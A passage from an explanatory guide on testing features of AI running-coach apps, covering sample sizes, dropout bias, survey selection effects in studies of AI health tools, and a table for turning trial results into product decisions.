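A study needs fewer participants if each person tries both versions, because each person's results with one version can be compared with their own results with the other. The small studies of harsh coaches used this design. It works less well for testing what happens when the tool is taken away, because losing the first version may still affect people while they use the second. Even a dozen users are enough to find out that a message is confusing or that the coach can't move a planned run to Friday.

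A small company can also record how much people run before the test and adjust for it. If earlier and later activity correlate at 0.58, the adjustment cuts the number of people needed by about a third (1 − 0.58² = 0.66), from 150 per group to 100. The company should also recruit extra people to allow for dropouts. Schimpf and colleagues could analyse only 62.5 per cent of the people they randomised. At that rate, a company would need to recruit 240 people to end up with 150.

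### Errors that flatter a tool

The company should keep everyone in the analysis, including people who quit, and count them in the group to which it assigned them. Otherwise, differences in who quits can bias the comparison, however many people it recruits. Suppose it assigns 100 users to a strict coach and 100 to a gentle one. Forty quit the strict coach and then run once a week, while the 60 who stay run four times. Ten quit the gentle coach and then run once a week, while the 90 who stay average 3.2 runs. The strict coach looks better if the company counts only current users (4.0 runs against 3.2), but the gentle coach is slightly ahead if it counts everyone (3.0 against 2.8).

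When people drop out also matters. In Schimpf's trial, dropout between the two sessions was similar in all three groups, but a check that began after the first session would have missed everyone who had already quit the questionnaire.

Surveys of current users have this bias built in. *Perceived support from AI health tools and exercise adherence among university students* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students at two Chinese universities three times over four weeks. Students were eligible only if they had used an AI health tool for at least a month, and at least three times in the past month for exercise support. The analysis covers 438 of the 684 students who started, and those 438 had used their tools for more than five months on average.

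Students who felt better supported by their tool at the start reported slightly better exercise adherence four weeks later, after allowing for their earlier adherence (a standardised coefficient of 0.15, where 0 means no relationship). Lu and colleagues traced part of this association through confidence and autonomous motivation. Multiplying the coefficients for the three links in this path (0.36 × 0.41 × 0.29) gives about 0.04, so the path the theory predicts accounts for a small part of the association.

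The survey can't show that the tools helped. Nobody assigned students to a tool, and all the main measures were self-reports. The adherence scale also covered students' emotional experience of exercise, which overlaps with motivation. Students who dropped out during the four weeks looked much like those who stayed, but the survey had already excluded anyone who gave up on a tool in the first month. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that people who found the tools unhelpful were less likely to be included.

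Song and colleagues' survey of 350 students has a similar problem, because it screened out anyone who wasn't using a fitness app. Its measure of "use" also included agreeing that apps had become an indispensable part of one's exercise life. A company might welcome that answer, but in a withdrawal test it could be a warning sign. A better approach is to begin with new users. *Digital Nudges Among New Gym Members* compared 12 weeks of electronic gym-visit records for people who did and didn't get WhatsApp messages.

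Self-reported progress can make accountability features look more effective than they are, as it may have done in Schimpf's trial, and novelty can do the same for any new feature. If the streak has a large effect in the first two weeks and none by the tenth, the average over 12 weeks won't show the decline, so the company should look at the results week by week.

### Turning results into decisions

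The team should write down its decisions before the test starts, including the smallest difference worth acting on. Legate and colleagues decided in advance to treat effects below 0.05 as too small to matter. By Lehr's rule, detecting an effect of that size takes 6,400 people per group, and they had more than 8,000. Few companies can test that many people, and most don't need to, because a difference that small would rarely change what they build.

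| Result | Likely meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use up and goal up, with some of the gain left after withdrawal | The feature helps | Keep it, and let people stop when they no longer need it |
| Use up and goal flat | It gets attention but doesn't get people running | Remove or redesign it, even if subscriptions rise |
| Goal up, then back to the level of people who never had the feature | It works only while it is on | Use it for short tasks; for long-term goals, offer it as continuing help or test fading it out |
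| Goal up, then below that level | It may have undermined motivation | Remove it for activities people enjoy, and repeat the test |
| Use down and goal up | People may need the app less | Keep the feature and stop treating lower use as a failure |
| No difference | The effect is absent, or the test was too small | If the test rules out a difference that matters, choose the version people prefer; otherwise test more users |

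Results can also conflict. Suppose the streak adds half a run a week, but users say they feel more pressured and run more out of guilt. The company shouldn't remove the streak because of those answers alone, since some people may accept the pressure if it helps them get fit. It also shouldn't release the streak to everyone just because users run more. It should wait for the withdrawal results before deciding. Until then, it should let anyone who dislikes the streak turn it off, but still count them in their original group.
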